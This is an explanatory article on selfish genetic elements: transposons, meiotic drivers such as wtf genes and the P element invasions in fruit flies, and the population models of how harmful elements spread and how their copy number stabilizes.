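# Selfish genetic elements and host defenses as a model of unintended replication

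## What is a selfish genetic element, and how can it spread while harming its host?

A selfish genetic element is a stretch of DNA that reaches the next generation more often than the genes around it, even though it doesn't help its host and often harms it. Some insert extra copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, and others disable the sperm or spores that lack them. *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer, 2026) describes these elements as widespread across the tree of life, though biologists long treated them as oddities. Genomes have evolved ways to silence and suppress them.

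Selfish genetic elements are probably the best-studied case of unintended replication. This happens when a system's copying machinery copies whatever is present, including things that don't benefit the system. It could happen in any system that copies information, including software and AI models. Biologists have a good understanding of the conditions under which it happens in living things.

### Fair inheritance

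DNA is a long molecule that cells can copy and read. A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects the organism, usually by specifying a protein. An organism's genome is all of its DNA, divided into long pieces called chromosomes. Many genes come in alternative versions called alleles. For example, the human blood groups A, B and O come from three alleles of one gene. Most animals and plants carry their chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent, so an individual can have two different alleles of the same gene.

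Only the germline, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, contributes DNA to the next generation. If a sequence multiplies in the liver, the new copies are lost when the animal dies.

Eggs and sperm form through meiosis, a cell division that halves the number of chromosomes. Each egg or sperm receives one chromosome from each pair, normally at random. An allele that a parent carries in one copy therefore reaches half of that parent's offspring on average. This is Mendel's law of segregation, and it is why biologists sometimes call meiosis "fair" (Ågren and Clark, 2018, *Selfish genetic elements*).

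If every allele reaches exactly half of its carriers' offspring, an allele can become more common, except by chance, only when its carriers have more offspring than other individuals do. Natural selection therefore tends to fill genomes with genes that are useful to organisms. An allele that reaches more than half of the offspring can become more common without being useful to its carriers.

### What "selfish" means here

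A replicator is anything that some process copies and whose own features affect how many copies result. The host is the larger system whose machinery does the copying and which bears the resulting harm. This definition does not require a replicator to do its own copying, so it includes genes. Chemistry World's *Why Richard Dawkins’ The selfish gene is only part of the story* objects to calling genes replicators because they have only ever replicated with the help of enzymes, and in evolution only inside cells, as parts of a genome. They do depend on other machinery in this way, and dependence on a host's machinery is what makes parasitism possible.

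John Werren and two colleagues named and formally defined selfish genetic elements in 1988. Werren (2011), in *Selfish genetic elements, genetic conflict, and evolutionary innovation*, restates the definition: a selfish genetic element has characteristics that enhance its own transmission relative to the rest of the individual's genome, and it is neutral or detrimental to the organism as a whole. The comparison with the rest of the genome separates selfish elements from genes that spread by helping their carrier. A gene for better eyesight may also spread quickly, but it does so by giving its carrier more offspring, which benefits every other gene in the same body just as much.

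Suppose a mutation happens to produce a substance that kills sperm lacking the mutation. Nearly all the surviving sperm then carry it, and so do nearly all the offspring. Over enough generations, the mutation spreads through the whole population. It spreads because more copies of it are passed on, so calling it "selfish" does not imply that it has a motive.

The biologist Richard Dawkins popularized the word "selfish" for genes in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He allowed himself to write as if genes had aims only if he could translate this language back into respectable terms. When the philosopher Mary Midgley read the book as a theory of human motives, Dawkins replied that he was not very interested in human emotional nature. He called every gene a selfish replicator, including those that build good eyes and strong hearts. The term "selfish genetic element" is narrower and refers only to a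 gene that gains at the expense of other genes.

### From curiosity to theory

The evidence came well before the theory. In 1928 the Russian geneticist Sergey Gershenson described a fruit fly X chromosome that was passed to more than its share of offspring. In 1945 the Swedish botanist Gunnar Östergren concluded that many B chromosomes, extra chromosomes that some plants carry but do not need, were purely parasitic. He wrote that they did not have to be useful to the plants and "need only be useful to themselves". Ågren and Clark quote this passage as the earliest clear statement of the idea.

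A few years later the American geneticist Barbara McClintock reported that some pieces of maize DNA move around the genome. One of them, which she named *Activator*, could trigger a second, *Dissociation*, causing chromosomes to break. Her findings drew little attention for about 15 years, until other researchers found similar mobile elements in bacteria and flies (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026, *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*). She received the Nobel Prize in 1983.

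Meanwhile, biologists were puzzled by the amount of DNA in genomes. Genome size varies about 7,000-fold among animals and has little to do with how complex the animal seems. Some salamanders have around 20 times as much DNA as humans, but nobody thought they needed 20 times as many kinds of genes. Biologists usually looked for some benefit that the extra DNA might bring to the organism.

Two papers published back to back in *Nature* in April 1980 rejected that response. One of them, Doolittle and Sapienza's *Selfish genes, the phenotype paradigm and genome evolution* (1980), called this habit the "phenotype paradigm", where phenotype means the organism's observable traits. Its central passage, reprinted in The Finch and Pea's *Quote of the day* (2012), argues that natural selection does not act on DNA only through its effects on the organism. Cells are also an environment in which sequences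 can replicate, mutate and evolve, so some DNA may be common simply because it is good at persisting there.

Orgel and Crick (1980) independently reached a similar view in *Selfish DNA*. They wrote that selfish DNA, in its purest form, spreads by forming additional copies of itself within the genome and makes no specific contribution to the phenotype. They compared it to a not-too-harmful parasite.

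Orgel and Crick used rough arithmetic to argue that such DNA can spread faster than natural selection removes it. If a genome of a billion units carries a useless sequence of 1,000 units, and the harm is proportional to the extra length, the carrier is worse off by one part in a million. Selection needs several times the reciprocal of that figure, or several million generations, to remove the sequence, and new copies can easily arise faster. Useless DNA stops accumulating only when it makes up so much of the genome that its bulk becomes a real burden.

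They expected hosts to occasionally find a use for some of these sequences, and they warned against calling every unexplained piece of DNA selfish. But they rejected the assumption that each piece must have a function, and they thought it would be "folly" to hunt obsessively for one.

The papers were controversial, and the debate has not fully ended. It resumed in 2012, when the ENCODE project, a large survey of human DNA, claimed a function for 80% of the genome. Still, according to Ågren and Clark, most biologists quickly accepted the more limited point that the presence of mobile DNA can be explained without any benefit to the organism.

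### Two routes to extra copies

Presgraves and colleagues explain that selfish elements mostly spread in one of two ways. Transposons, which include McClintock's mobile elements, over-replicate by producing extra copies that insert at new places in the genome. Meiotic drivers stay at one place in the genome but get into more than half of the functional eggs, sperm or spores by disabling or outcompeting the ones without the driver.

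For a rare element, the two routes have much the same effect, because extra copying within the genome also gets the element into more than the usual half of the offspring. A transposon on one chromosome of a pair reaches half of the offspring, like any other sequence. If it puts a second copy on a chromosome from another pair, each copy has an independent one-half chance of reaching a given child, so a quarter of the children receive neither and three quarters receive at least one. With three copies on chromosomes from three different pairs, the share is seven eighths.

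### How much harm an element can do and still spread

Orgel and Crick had in mind a slight burden on the host. Two years later, Hickey (1982), in *Selfish DNA*, built a mathematical model of transposons and found that an element can spread through a population even if it does major damage to its host.

Let *k* be the share of a carrier's offspring that inherit the element, and let *s* be its cost, meaning the fraction by which it lowers the number of offspring. In a population of steady size, an individual without the element leaves two offspring on average, because every child has two parents. A carrier leaves 2(1 − *s*). While the element is rare, nearly every carrier has one copy and mates with a non-carrier, so a child can get the element from only one side. The average number of new carriers that one carrier produces is therefore

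R = 2*k*(1 − *s*)

and the element spreads if this number, its reproduction number, is above 1.

An ordinary allele with fair inheritance has *k* = 1/2. If it is harmless, *s* = 0, so R is exactly 1 and the allele neither spreads nor declines. If it does any harm, R is 1 − *s* and the allele declines. When *k* is 0.95, the condition for spreading becomes 1.9(1 − *s*) > 1, which holds for any *s* below about 0.47, so the allele can spread even if it nearly halves the number of offspring its carriers have.

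Many elements distort inheritance in only one sex. Assume that half of the carriers are male, that the element reaches a share *k* of the males' offspring and the usual half of the females', and that the cost falls on both sexes. The average share is then (*k* + 1/2)/2, and the condition becomes

(*k* + 1/2)(1 − *s*) > 1

With *k* = 0.95 the highest tolerable cost falls to about 31%.

| Share of offspring that inherit the element (*k*) | Highest cost if both sexes distort | Highest cost if one sex distorts |
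|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 17% | 9% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 47% | 31% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 33% |

Values near the bottom of the table occur in nature. For example, male house mice that carry a single copy of one driver pass it to 90% to 100% of their offspring.

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, derive the two-sex condition from a full population model. They write the share as (1 + *t*)/2, where *t* measures the bias, and find that an element that reduces its carriers' offspring by a fraction *c* spreads if *c* < *t*(1 − *c*). Substituting *t* = 2*k* − 1 and *c* = *s* gives the formula above. The element spreads when it gains more offspring through its bias (the right-hand side) than it loses because its carriers have fewer offspring (the left-hand side). Harm to the organism counts only as a loss to set against that gain.

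An element can also spread quickly. With *k* = 0.95 and a 20% reduction in host fitness, R is 1.52, so an element present in one individual in 10,000 reaches one in 100 after about 11 generations.

A reproduction number is an average, so even when it is above 1, a new element carried by a handful of individuals can still disappear by chance. Its initial spread also depends on the harm to carriers with one copy, since carriers with two hardly exist yet. In the model from *Modeling the Evolution of Female Meiotic Drive in Maize*, a driver that harmed only plants with two copies could always invade. But it took over the whole population for only about 1.5% of the parameter values, because two-copy plants became common as the driver spread, and the harm to them halted its rise. When the simulation drew the levels of harm at random, without this restriction, the driver invaded for only about 6%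 of the values. Biased inheritance gives an element an advantage, but often not enough for it to invade or take over.

When one copy does all the harm, as in Scott and West's model, this limit does not apply, and an element that can invade spreads to every individual. It then has no rival allele left to displace, so it gains nothing from the bias, but every individual still suffers the harm. In this way, natural selection can leave a species worse off than it was.

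### Why harmful elements need sex

All of this assumes that hosts mix their genes with those of other hosts. If hosts instead reproduce by cloning themselves, each offspring receives the entire genome, so a selfish element has no transmission advantage over other genes. A carrier leaves 1 − *s* times as many offspring as its competitors, so the element's R relative to them is 1 − *s*, and any reduction in host fitness makes the element decline. Extra copies within the genome do not help, since they only add to the burden on the lineage that contains them.

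Outcrossing, or sex between unrelated individuals, changes this because it brings the element into genomes that did not have it. Copies then survive in other family lines even if the original one dies out. In his subtitle, Hickey calls selfish DNA "a sexually-transmitted nuclear parasite", where "nuclear" means that it lives in the cell nucleus.

Self-fertilization, which is common in plants, limits the spread of selfish elements much as cloning does. After some generations, nearly every individual has either two copies of an element or none, so the element rarely occurs alongside a rival allele it could displace. However, Ågren and Clark note that selfing also tends to reduce effective population size, so harmful elements may persist in selfing species because selection against them is weaker.

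A selfish genetic element needs a way into new hosts, and sex is the most common one. Bacteria reproduce by dividing, but they can also pick up DNA from one another. Mobile DNA makes up between 0% and 21% of their genomes, and Werren reports that the share is higher in bacteria with more exposure to other bacterial lineages. This fits the idea that opportunity for transfer, more than any benefit to the host, determines how much mobile DNA bacteria carry.

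### A test in yeast

Goddard, Greig and Burt (2001), in *Outcrossed sex allows a selfish gene to invade yeast populations*, tested the argument about outcrossing experimentally. Baker's yeast is convenient because researchers can control whether it mates with relatives or with unrelated yeast. The selfish element was VDE, a homing endonuclease gene, which encodes an enzyme that cuts DNA at one particular site. VDE sits in the middle of that site, so the enzyme cuts only chromosomes that lack the gene. The cell then repairs the break using the intact partner chromosome as a template, which copies VDE across. According to the Saccharomyces Genome Database, all four spores produced by meiosis can then contain the gene, instead of the usual two.

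The researchers followed VDE in six replicate outcrossed and inbred populations. Its frequency rose from 0.21 to 0.55 in four generations under outcrossing but did not change under inbreeding. The outcrossed results best fit a model in which 82% of individuals came from outcrossing and VDE reached 74% of the spores of cells with one copy, rather than the 50% that Mendel's law predicts.

These numbers agree well with the simple theory. If *p* is the frequency of VDE, about 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the outcrossed individuals carry one copy, and in each of them VDE's share rises from 0.50 to 0.74. The frequency should therefore increase by roughly 0.82 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 0.24 per generation. Starting from 0.21, it should reach about 0.54 after four generations.

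The experiment provides less evidence about harm. The flat line in the inbred populations implies that VDE changes the rate of ordinary cell division by less than 1%, so it is nearly harmless to its host. Goddard and colleagues showed that a selfish gene needs outcrossing to spread, but they did not test how much harm it could do and still spread with outcrossing. The argument here still relies on the models for that.

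*Diverse mating phenotypes impact the spread of wtf meiotic drivers* points out that several other fungi, including fission yeast, seem to be exceptions to the rule that meiotic drivers do badly in species that rarely outcross. The rule may be too strict, because inbreeding slows a driver in proportion to how rarely outcrossing happens, and only complete inbreeding stops a harmless one. In a population where one mating in ten is an outcross, an element like VDE would still spread, at about an eighth of the speed seen in the experiment. But much less harm to its host would be enough to stop it, around a 5% reduction in fitness.

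## How do transposons multiply, and what limits their number?

VDE, the yeast element, inserts at only one site, so a cell with paired chromosomes can hold at most two copies. Transposons can insert at many sites, and a genome can hold thousands of copies of a single transposon. The number depends on how fast the copies multiply, how often they disappear and how much harm they do.

### Cut-and-paste

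Some transposons, including McClintock's *Activator*, move as DNA. A complete element of this kind contains a gene for the enzyme transposase and has short matching sequences at its two ends. The cell makes transposase as it would any other protein. The enzyme then enters the nucleus, binds to the element's ends, cuts the element out and inserts it somewhere else.

*From the cauldron of conflict* (Blumenstiel, 2024) describes two ways cut-and-paste transposons gain copies, even though moving an element doesn't by itself create a second one.

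The first is DNA repair. Cutting out the element leaves a break in the chromosome, and the cell often repairs it by copying the matching stretch from another chromosome. If that stretch still contains the transposon, the repair puts a copy back at the old site, while the original is now at the new one. VDE spreads through the same kind of repair. If the matching stretch has no transposon, the old site stays empty and the total doesn't change.

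The second depends on timing. A cell copies its DNA before it divides, and it copies some parts of a chromosome earlier than others. Suppose it has just copied the stretch with the transposon, so that there are two transposons, one for each daughter cell. If one of them then jumps to a stretch that the cell has not copied yet, it is copied again along with that stretch. The two daughter cells then have three transposons between them instead of two.

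### Copy-and-paste

Retrotransposons multiply through RNA, the molecule that cells make as a working copy of a gene. The cell copies the element's DNA into RNA, and an enzyme called reverse transcriptase turns the RNA back into DNA, which ends up at a new site. The original stays in place, so each completed round adds a copy. One element can also produce many RNA molecules, each of which could become a new insertion.

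Retrotransposons come in two main groups. LTR retrotransposons, named after the long terminal repeats at their ends, closely resemble retroviruses such as HIV. Their reverse transcription takes place outside the nucleus. They can build virus-like particles, but most lack the envelope protein that would let these particles infect other cells.

The other group, the LINEs, carry out reverse transcription inside the nucleus, directly at the new site. The human version, LINE-1 or L1, encodes two proteins. One binds to the RNA and helps to handle it. The other cuts the chromosome at the target site and uses the cut end to start building DNA from the RNA template, so cutting, copying and inserting are parts of a single reaction.

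### Parasites of parasites

A transposase acts on any stretch of DNA with the right ends, whether or not that stretch contains a transposase gene. An element can therefore lose its gene and still move, as long as a complete element elsewhere in the genome supplies the enzyme. Biologists call such elements non-autonomous. McClintock's *Dissociation* is one of them, which is why it moved only in plants that also had *Activator*.

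The most successful example in humans is Alu, which has more than a million copies and makes up about a tenth of the genome. Alu is only about 300 DNA letters long and encodes no protein, so it depends on L1's enzyme. L1's proteins tend to attach to the RNA molecule that encoded them, which favors L1's own RNA. But Alu descends from a gene whose RNA binds to ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. The usual explanation for Alu's success is that its RNA sits at the ribosome and can capture the L1 enzyme just as the ribosome finishes making it.

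Alu thus parasitizes L1 roughly as L1 parasitizes the human genome. It relies on L1's enzymes to copy itself, and by occupying them it may reduce the copying of L1. If the last working L1 disappeared, Alu could no longer multiply.

Non-autonomous elements can spread quickly in other organisms too. In *Massive colonization of protein-coding exons by selfish genetic elements* (2021), Sellis, Guérin and colleagues sequenced the germline genomes of nine species of *Paramecium*, a genus of single-celled organisms. They found that some families of mobile elements, including non-autonomous ones that had arrived from other species, had gained tens to thousands of new copies.

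### Why the number does not rise forever

Charlesworth and Charlesworth (1983), in *The population dynamics of transposable elements*, worked out the conditions under which the number of copies stabilizes. Their model assumes a large, randomly mating population and a genome with many possible insertion sites.

Let *n* be the average number of copies per individual. Each copy produces new copies at a rate *u* per generation, and copies drop out of the genome at a rate *v*. Selection removes copies as well, because individuals with more of them have fewer offspring. Let *c*(*n*) be the fraction by which one more copy lowers the number of offspring of an individual that already has *n*. If all these quantities are small, the change in the average per generation is about

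Δ*n* = *n*[*u* − *v* − *c*(*n*)]

Each copy leaves R = 1 + *u* − *v* − *c*(*n*) copies in the next generation, where R is the reproduction number from the previous section. The copy number is steady when R is 1, which happens when one more copy lowers the host's fitness by exactly *u* − *v*.

The formula includes only the harm done by an additional copy, not the total harm, because selection acts only on differences between individuals within a population. If everyone has about 50 copies, the harm those copies do is common to all and gives nobody an advantage, but selection can still favor individuals with 45 copies over those with 55.

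Now suppose that every copy does the same proportional harm *s*, regardless of how many others there are. The number of copies then changes by *n*(*u* − *v* − *s*), and the expression in brackets has the same sign at every *n*. If *s* is smaller than *u* − *v*, the number rises until the sites are full or the population collapses. If *s* is larger, the element disappears. If the two are exactly equal, the number holds steady, but the slightest change in any of the rates would upset that balance.

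For the number of copies to stabilize, each extra copy must reduce the host's fitness more than the last, by less than *u* − *v* when copies are few and by more than *u* − *v* when they are many. Alternatively, copying itself must slow as copies accumulate, which can happen when the host silences transposons.

A made-up example shows how this works. Let the natural logarithm of the number of offspring fall by (*b*/2)*n*², so that one more copy costs about *bn*. The number is steady when *bn* = *u* − *v*, which gives

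*n* = (*u* − *v*)/*b*

With *u* − *v* = 0.0001 and *b* = 0.000002, the number settles at 50 copies. At 25 copies, an extra copy lowers fitness by 0.00005, half the net copying rate (*u* − *v*), so the number rises. At 100 copies, an extra copy lowers fitness by 0.0002, twice the net copying rate, so the number falls. The 50 copies together reduce the number of offspring by only 0.25%. If *u* − *v* were twice as large, the population would settle at 100 copies and have about 1% fewer offspring, so the total harm increases with the square of the net copying rate.

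Charlesworth and Charlesworth used this kind of result to dispute the geneticist John Brookfield, who had argued that selection could limit transposons only at numbers so high that many individuals would die. In one of their examples, the population settled at about 12.6 copies and had 95.5% as many offspring as it would have had without the element.

In *Blessing or curse*, Huang and Lee (2024) tested the argument with simulated populations of 10,000 individuals. They compared three ways harm could add up, each with 25 combinations of copying rate and harm. The first simulations left out silencing.

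| How the harm adds up | Relative number of offspring with *n* copies | Did the number of copies settle? |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy subtracts the same amount | 1 − *sn* | Only when *s* was about a tenth of *u* |
| Each copy removes the same fraction | (1 − *s*)ⁿ | Never |
| Each copy hurts more than the last | 1 − *sn*² | Under a wide range of conditions |

In the other cases, the element vanished or the population crashed. In the first row, the exception, each copy subtracts a fixed amount from the relative number of offspring. That amount is a growing share of what is left, so the proportional loss per copy rises, but only slowly. According to the formula, the number of copies settles only when the relative number of offspring has fallen to about *s*/*u*, or roughly a tenth.

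### Does each copy really hurt more than the last?

The harm from transposons may grow faster than their number. Transposon copies are nearly identical, so a cell can wrongly pair copies from different sites when it lines up chromosomes to exchange pieces. The exchange then deletes or rearranges long stretches of DNA, which is often very harmful. The risk depends on the number of pairs of copies, which increases much faster than the number of copies. Doubling the copies from 50 to 100 roughly quadruples the pairs, from 1,225 to 4,950.

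Direct evidence is harder to get. Charlesworth and Charlesworth pointed to experiments in which harmful mutations accumulated on fruit fly chromosomes and each additional mutation seemed to do more damage than the last. Huang and Lee cite evidence of the same pattern among transposons, as well as a study with conflicting results.

The harm done by each extra copy is hard to measure because it is so small. Huang and Lee put the copying rate of established transposon families at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per copy per generation, and the natural rate of loss is lower still. If the number of copies is stable, one more copy should therefore reduce its host's offspring by no more than about 0.01%. Charlesworth and Charlesworth considered it futile to look for such a difference by comparing flies with more and fewer copies.

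The measured rates are evidence that slower copying alone doesn't limit the number of transposons. If it did, *u* would have to fall to *v*, and Huang and Lee note that this would require a drop of several orders of magnitude, which the measurements don't show. Silencing may greatly slow copying, but some selection against carriers still seems necessary.

Copy number also grows slowly in the model. In the example above, an element would need about 39,000 generations to go from one copy per individual to 25. Some transposons have spread through whole species in a tiny fraction of that time.

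### The P element

In the mid-1970s, geneticists mated wild fruit flies (*Drosophila melanogaster*) with laboratory strains kept in captivity since the early 1900s. The offspring of wild fathers and laboratory mothers were often sterile and had many mutations and broken chromosomes, according to *Mechanism and regulation of P element transposition*. The cause was the P element, a cut-and-paste transposon carried by the wild flies but not the laboratory strains.

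There were two possible explanations. Either the laboratory strains had lost the P element in captivity, or the element had entered the wild population after people collected the ancestors of those strains. *Genetic exchange in eukaryotes through horizontal transfer* sets out the evidence for a recent arrival:

- Strains collected before 1950 have no trace of the element.
- The copies in *D. melanogaster* hardly differ from one another, so they have had little time to accumulate mutations.
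- The closest relatives of *D. melanogaster* did not have the element, but a distant relative from the Americas, *Drosophila willistoni*, did.
- The P elements of *D. melanogaster* and *D. willistoni* differ by a single DNA letter out of about 2,900, even though the two species separated more than 50 million years ago.

The last point most clearly shows that the P element crossed from one species to the other, which biologists call horizontal transfer. If both species had inherited it from a common ancestor, their versions should differ at least as much as their other genes do. Nobody knows what carried it, though viruses and parasitic mites are candidates.

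Pianezza, Scarpa and colleagues (2024), in *Spoink, a LTR retrotransposon, invaded D. melanogaster populations in the 1990s*, checked the dates of the P element's invasion against the genomes of flies collected over the last two hundred years. The P element was absent from flies collected up to 1962 and present in those collected from 1967 on. This fits earlier estimates of an invasion between 1950 and 1980. The sample included old museum specimens, which cannot have lost a transposon during decades of laboratory breeding.

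In experimental populations, the P element spreads through the whole population within 20 to 60 generations. Wild flies have about 15 generations a year, so a local population could go from having no P elements to having them throughout in one to four years. To become a thousand times more common in 40 generations, an element needs a net gain of about 19% per generation (R ≈ 1.19), which is over a thousand times the copying rate of established families. The P element spread across the world at this kind of speed even though it made some of its hosts' offspring sterile.

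The P element then crossed into *Drosophila simulans*, a close relative that also lives alongside people in much of the world. *Hybrid Dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans Associated with a Rapid Invasion* (Hill, Schlötterer and Betancourt, 2016) surveyed 631 strains collected from three continents over 27 years. The element had spread rapidly and nearly simultaneously in the regions studied, and it first appears in European samples from 2006. *The P element invaded rapidly and caused hybrid dysgenesis in natural populations* (Yoshitake, Inomata and colleagues, 2018) reports it in Japan from 2008 on. South American flies collected between 2002 and 2009 did not have it, but *Tracking a recent horizontal transfer event* (Nascimento, Silva and colleagues, 2020) reports it in every fly sampled at five places in Brazil in 2018 and 2019.

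The two species had lived side by side for decades before the element crossed over. It then reached several continents in only about a decade. Crossing between species seems to be rare, but an element spreads quickly within a species that has no defense.

### Other recent invasions

The P element's invasion of *D. melanogaster* was one of a series that researchers have dated using old strains and museum flies. Pianezza and colleagues found the retrotransposon *Spoink* by comparing the genomes of strains from the 1950s and 1960s with those of strains collected since 2003. The older genomes had only short, decayed fragments that resembled it, but the newer ones had an average of 16 full-length copies.

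They then examined 183 strains collected between 1960 and 2015. *Spoink* was absent from nearly all those collected up to 1983 and present in nearly all those collected from 1993 on. One strain from 1979 had it, possibly through contamination, and one of seven strains from Zimbabwe in 1993 lacked it, possibly because the invasion was still under way there. *Spoink* had therefore spread unnoticed around the world in about ten years, in one of the most closely studied animals in biology.

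| Element | Period of spread in *D. melanogaster* | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| *Opus*, *Blood*, *412* | 1850–1933 | *D. simulans* or its close relatives |
| *I-element*, *Hobo*, *Tirant* | 1930–1960 | *D. simulans* or its close relatives |
| P element | 1950–1980 | *D. willistoni* or a close relative |
| *Spoink* | 1983–1993 | *D. willistoni* or a close relative |
| *Transib1* | 2013–2016 | *D. simulans* |

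Pianezza and colleagues counted the first eight of these in 2024. In *Spatiotemporal Tracking of Three Novel Transposable Element Invasions in Drosophila melanogaster* (2025), Pianezza, Scarpa and colleagues reported three more from the last 30 years, bringing the total to at least eleven. *Transib1* was found in a few samples from North America and Europe in 2014 and in every sampled population in 2016. *Transposable elements contribute substantially to naturally occurring genetic lethality in Drosophila melanogaster* identifies some *Transib1* insertions as lethal.

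Transposons have also spread through related species. In *Double trouble*, Scarpa, Pianezza and colleagues (2025) found that *Spoink* and another retrotransposon, *Shellder*, spread through *D. simulans* between about 1995 and 2015. Both then reached species that live only on Mauritius and the Seychelles, probably when *D. simulans* interbred with them. In the Mauritius species, three strains from before 1980 had neither element, while all nine strains from 2006 had both.

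A rate of eight invasions every 200 years is probably unusual. *D. melanogaster* has a little over 124 known transposon families, and at that rate they would all have arrived in about 3,000 years. Scarpa and colleagues suspect that people are indirectly responsible. *D. melanogaster* and *D. simulans* reached the Americas about 200 years ago, probably with human help, and met *D. willistoni* and other species whose transposons previously had no route into them.

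Moving to a new species may also be how transposons persist in the long run. *On the origin of the P-element invasion in Drosophila simulans* (Wierzbicki, Pianezza and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which an element enters a new species, multiplies until the host silences it, and then slowly loses the ability to copy itself as mutations accumulate. An element that gets into another species before it loses that ability can start the cycle again.

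### What accumulates in the genome

The copying rate in the model applies to working copies, but most transposon DNA in a genome may consist of copies that no longer work. A dead copy often does so little harm that selection removes it very slowly, as Orgel and Crick calculated. Dead copies can therefore pile up as long as some working ones remain to produce more.

Transposons make up 83% of the maize genome. About 45% of the human genome derives from transposons, according to the first draft of its sequence, published in 2001. Methods that recognize older and more decayed copies give higher figures. By comparison, the protein-coding parts of genes make up less than 2% of the human genome.

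Almost none of this DNA can still move. The human genome contains about 500,000 copies of L1, but most are fragments because reverse transcription often stops before it reaches the end of the RNA. Only about 80 to 100 copies in an average person can still replicate. These also supply the enzymes Alu uses to copy itself. Human cut-and-paste transposons appear to have been inactive for tens of millions of years.

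## How do some genes reach more than half of the offspring?

Meiotic drivers, unlike transposons, spread without moving to new places in the genome. Some destroy the sperm or spores that lack them, and others end up in the egg more than half the time. Homing genes copy themselves onto the partner chromosome, so nearly every egg, sperm or spore may receive them.

### Killing sperm and spores that lack the driver

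Fission yeast is a single-celled fungus that makes four spores in each meiosis. If the parent cell has one copy of a driver, two of the four spores inherit it. The *wtf* genes, a large family found in fission yeasts, kill the other two.

A single *wtf* driver gene encodes both a poison and its antidote. According to *Recombination shapes the diversification of the wtf meiotic drivers*, the cell can start reading the gene at either of two points. The shorter product is the poison and the longer one is the antidote. The poison gets into all four spores, but only the spores that inherit the gene have the antidote.

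*Functional constraints of wtf killer meiotic drivers* (Nidamangala Srinivasa, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains how the antidote works. The poison molecules clump together, and the size of the clumps seems to affect how toxic they are. The antidote joins the clumps because it is nearly the same protein. It also has an extra piece at one end, which causes the cell to send the whole clump to the vacuole, where fungi break down waste.

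Since the two proteins share most of their sequence, one mutation can change both, and a new poison can appear together with a matching antidote. But a mutation can also leave the antidote unable to neutralize the poison, as in *wtf* genes that Nidamangala Srinivasa and colleagues engineered. A gene like this kills the spores that inherit it, so it should be rare in nature, though the researchers suspect that such mutations cause some of the infertility in wild yeast.

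An antidote also generally fails against the poisons of distantly related *wtf* genes. If the two chromosomes of a pair carry different drivers at the same place, every spore lacks one of the antidotes, so the poisons can kill the spores and both drivers can be lost.

Presgraves and colleagues describe the two main parts of *Segregation Distorter*, a driver in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. One is a shortened duplicate of a normal gene, whose protein reaches all the developing sperm. The other is *Responder*, a long run of repeated DNA that makes a chromosome sensitive to this protein. As sperm mature, their DNA has to be packed very tightly. Chromosomes with a sensitive *Responder* fail to pack properly, and the sperm containing them are lost. The driver's own chromosome survives without an antidote because its version of *Responder* isn't sensitive.

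The *t* haplotype is the mouse driver that carrier males pass to 90% to 100% of their offspring. A haplotype is a set of alleles on the same chromosome that tend to be inherited together. The *t* haplotype covers a large part of chromosome 17 and makes sperm without it swim badly. At least four of its genes act before meiosis, which may be how their products affect all the sperm. These products are thought to disrupt a protein that controls the sperm's tail. Sperm with the *t* haplotype make an altered version of that protein, which partly restores their swimming and doesn't spread to other sperm.

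Some drivers may also use the host's own genes to kill competing sperm. The University of Utah reports that a fruit fly gene called *Overdrive* normally detects and eliminates abnormal sperm, and that selfish chromosomes use this check to destroy sperm that lack them.

### Why killing alone isn't enough

A driver that kills every rival reaches all of the surviving offspring, but killing rivals doesn't by itself create any more copies of the driver.

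The bread mold *Neurospora sitophila* normally makes eight spores in each spore sac. *An introgressed gene causes meiotic drive in Neurospora sitophila* reports that when a strain with the spore-killing gene *Sk-1* is crossed with a strain without it, only four spores are viable, and all four carry *Sk-1*. Fair inheritance would also have produced four spores with *Sk-1*, along with four without it, so the killing doubles the gene's share of the viable spores without making more copies of it.

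In the formula R = 2*k*(1 − *s*), this killer has *k* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, so R is exactly 1. A weaker killer does no better. If it destroys a fraction *d* of the rival spores, then

*k* = 1/(2 − *d*) and *s* = *d*/2

and R is again exactly 1, whatever the value of *d*. A killer that destroys half of its rivals, for example, reaches two thirds of the survivors but reduces their number by a quarter.

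Any further disadvantage makes a rare killer decline. The model in *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives* includes one such disadvantage by assuming that the poison does some harm to all of a carrier's gametes (eggs, sperm or spores), including those with the antidote.

The calculation changes when the killer is common. If the population stays the same size, the deaths leave room for other individuals. While the killer is rare, nearly all of that room goes to individuals without it. Let *p* be the killer's frequency in a large fungal population where strains mate at random. A fraction 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the crosses are between a killer strain and a sensitive one, and each of those loses half of its spores. The killer's frequency in the next generation is then

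*p*′ = *p*/[1 − *p*(1 − *p*)]

At a frequency of one in 1,000, the killer grows by only about 0.1% per generation and takes about 1,000 generations to reach one half. At a frequency of one in ten, it grows by about 10% per generation. If the killer also reduced its carriers' survival by 1%, it would have to reach a frequency of about 1% before it grew at all.

So how do killers become common in the first place? They can do so if the surviving gametes or offspring make up for the dead ones. There are several ways this could happen:

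- **Surplus sperm.** Males usually make far more sperm than they need, so a male that loses half of them may still father as many offspring. If there is no loss of fertility and the killer reaches all of his offspring, R is 1.5, since only males distort inheritance. The advantage is smaller when females mate with several males, because a male with fewer working sperm is then likely to lose out to the others.
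- **Competition between siblings.** A mother may have room, milk or nutrients for only some of the embryos she conceives. If the embryos without the driver die early, more of their siblings can survive, and those siblings carry the driver.
- **Small local groups.** If ten spores colonize a patch of food and one has the killer, its local frequency is one in ten even if it is very rare elsewhere. If the patch can feed only a fixed number of descendants, the killer gains about 10% there in the first generation.

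With full compensation in both sexes, a perfect killer could rise from a frequency of one in 1,000 to more than half in about ten generations, instead of 1,000 generations. The same killing mechanism can therefore succeed in one species and fail in another.

### Getting into the egg

Female meiosis in animals and plants usually yields only one egg. The other products, called polar bodies in animals, don't contribute to the offspring. A driver can therefore gain without reducing the number of eggs if its chromosome ends up in the egg more than half the time.

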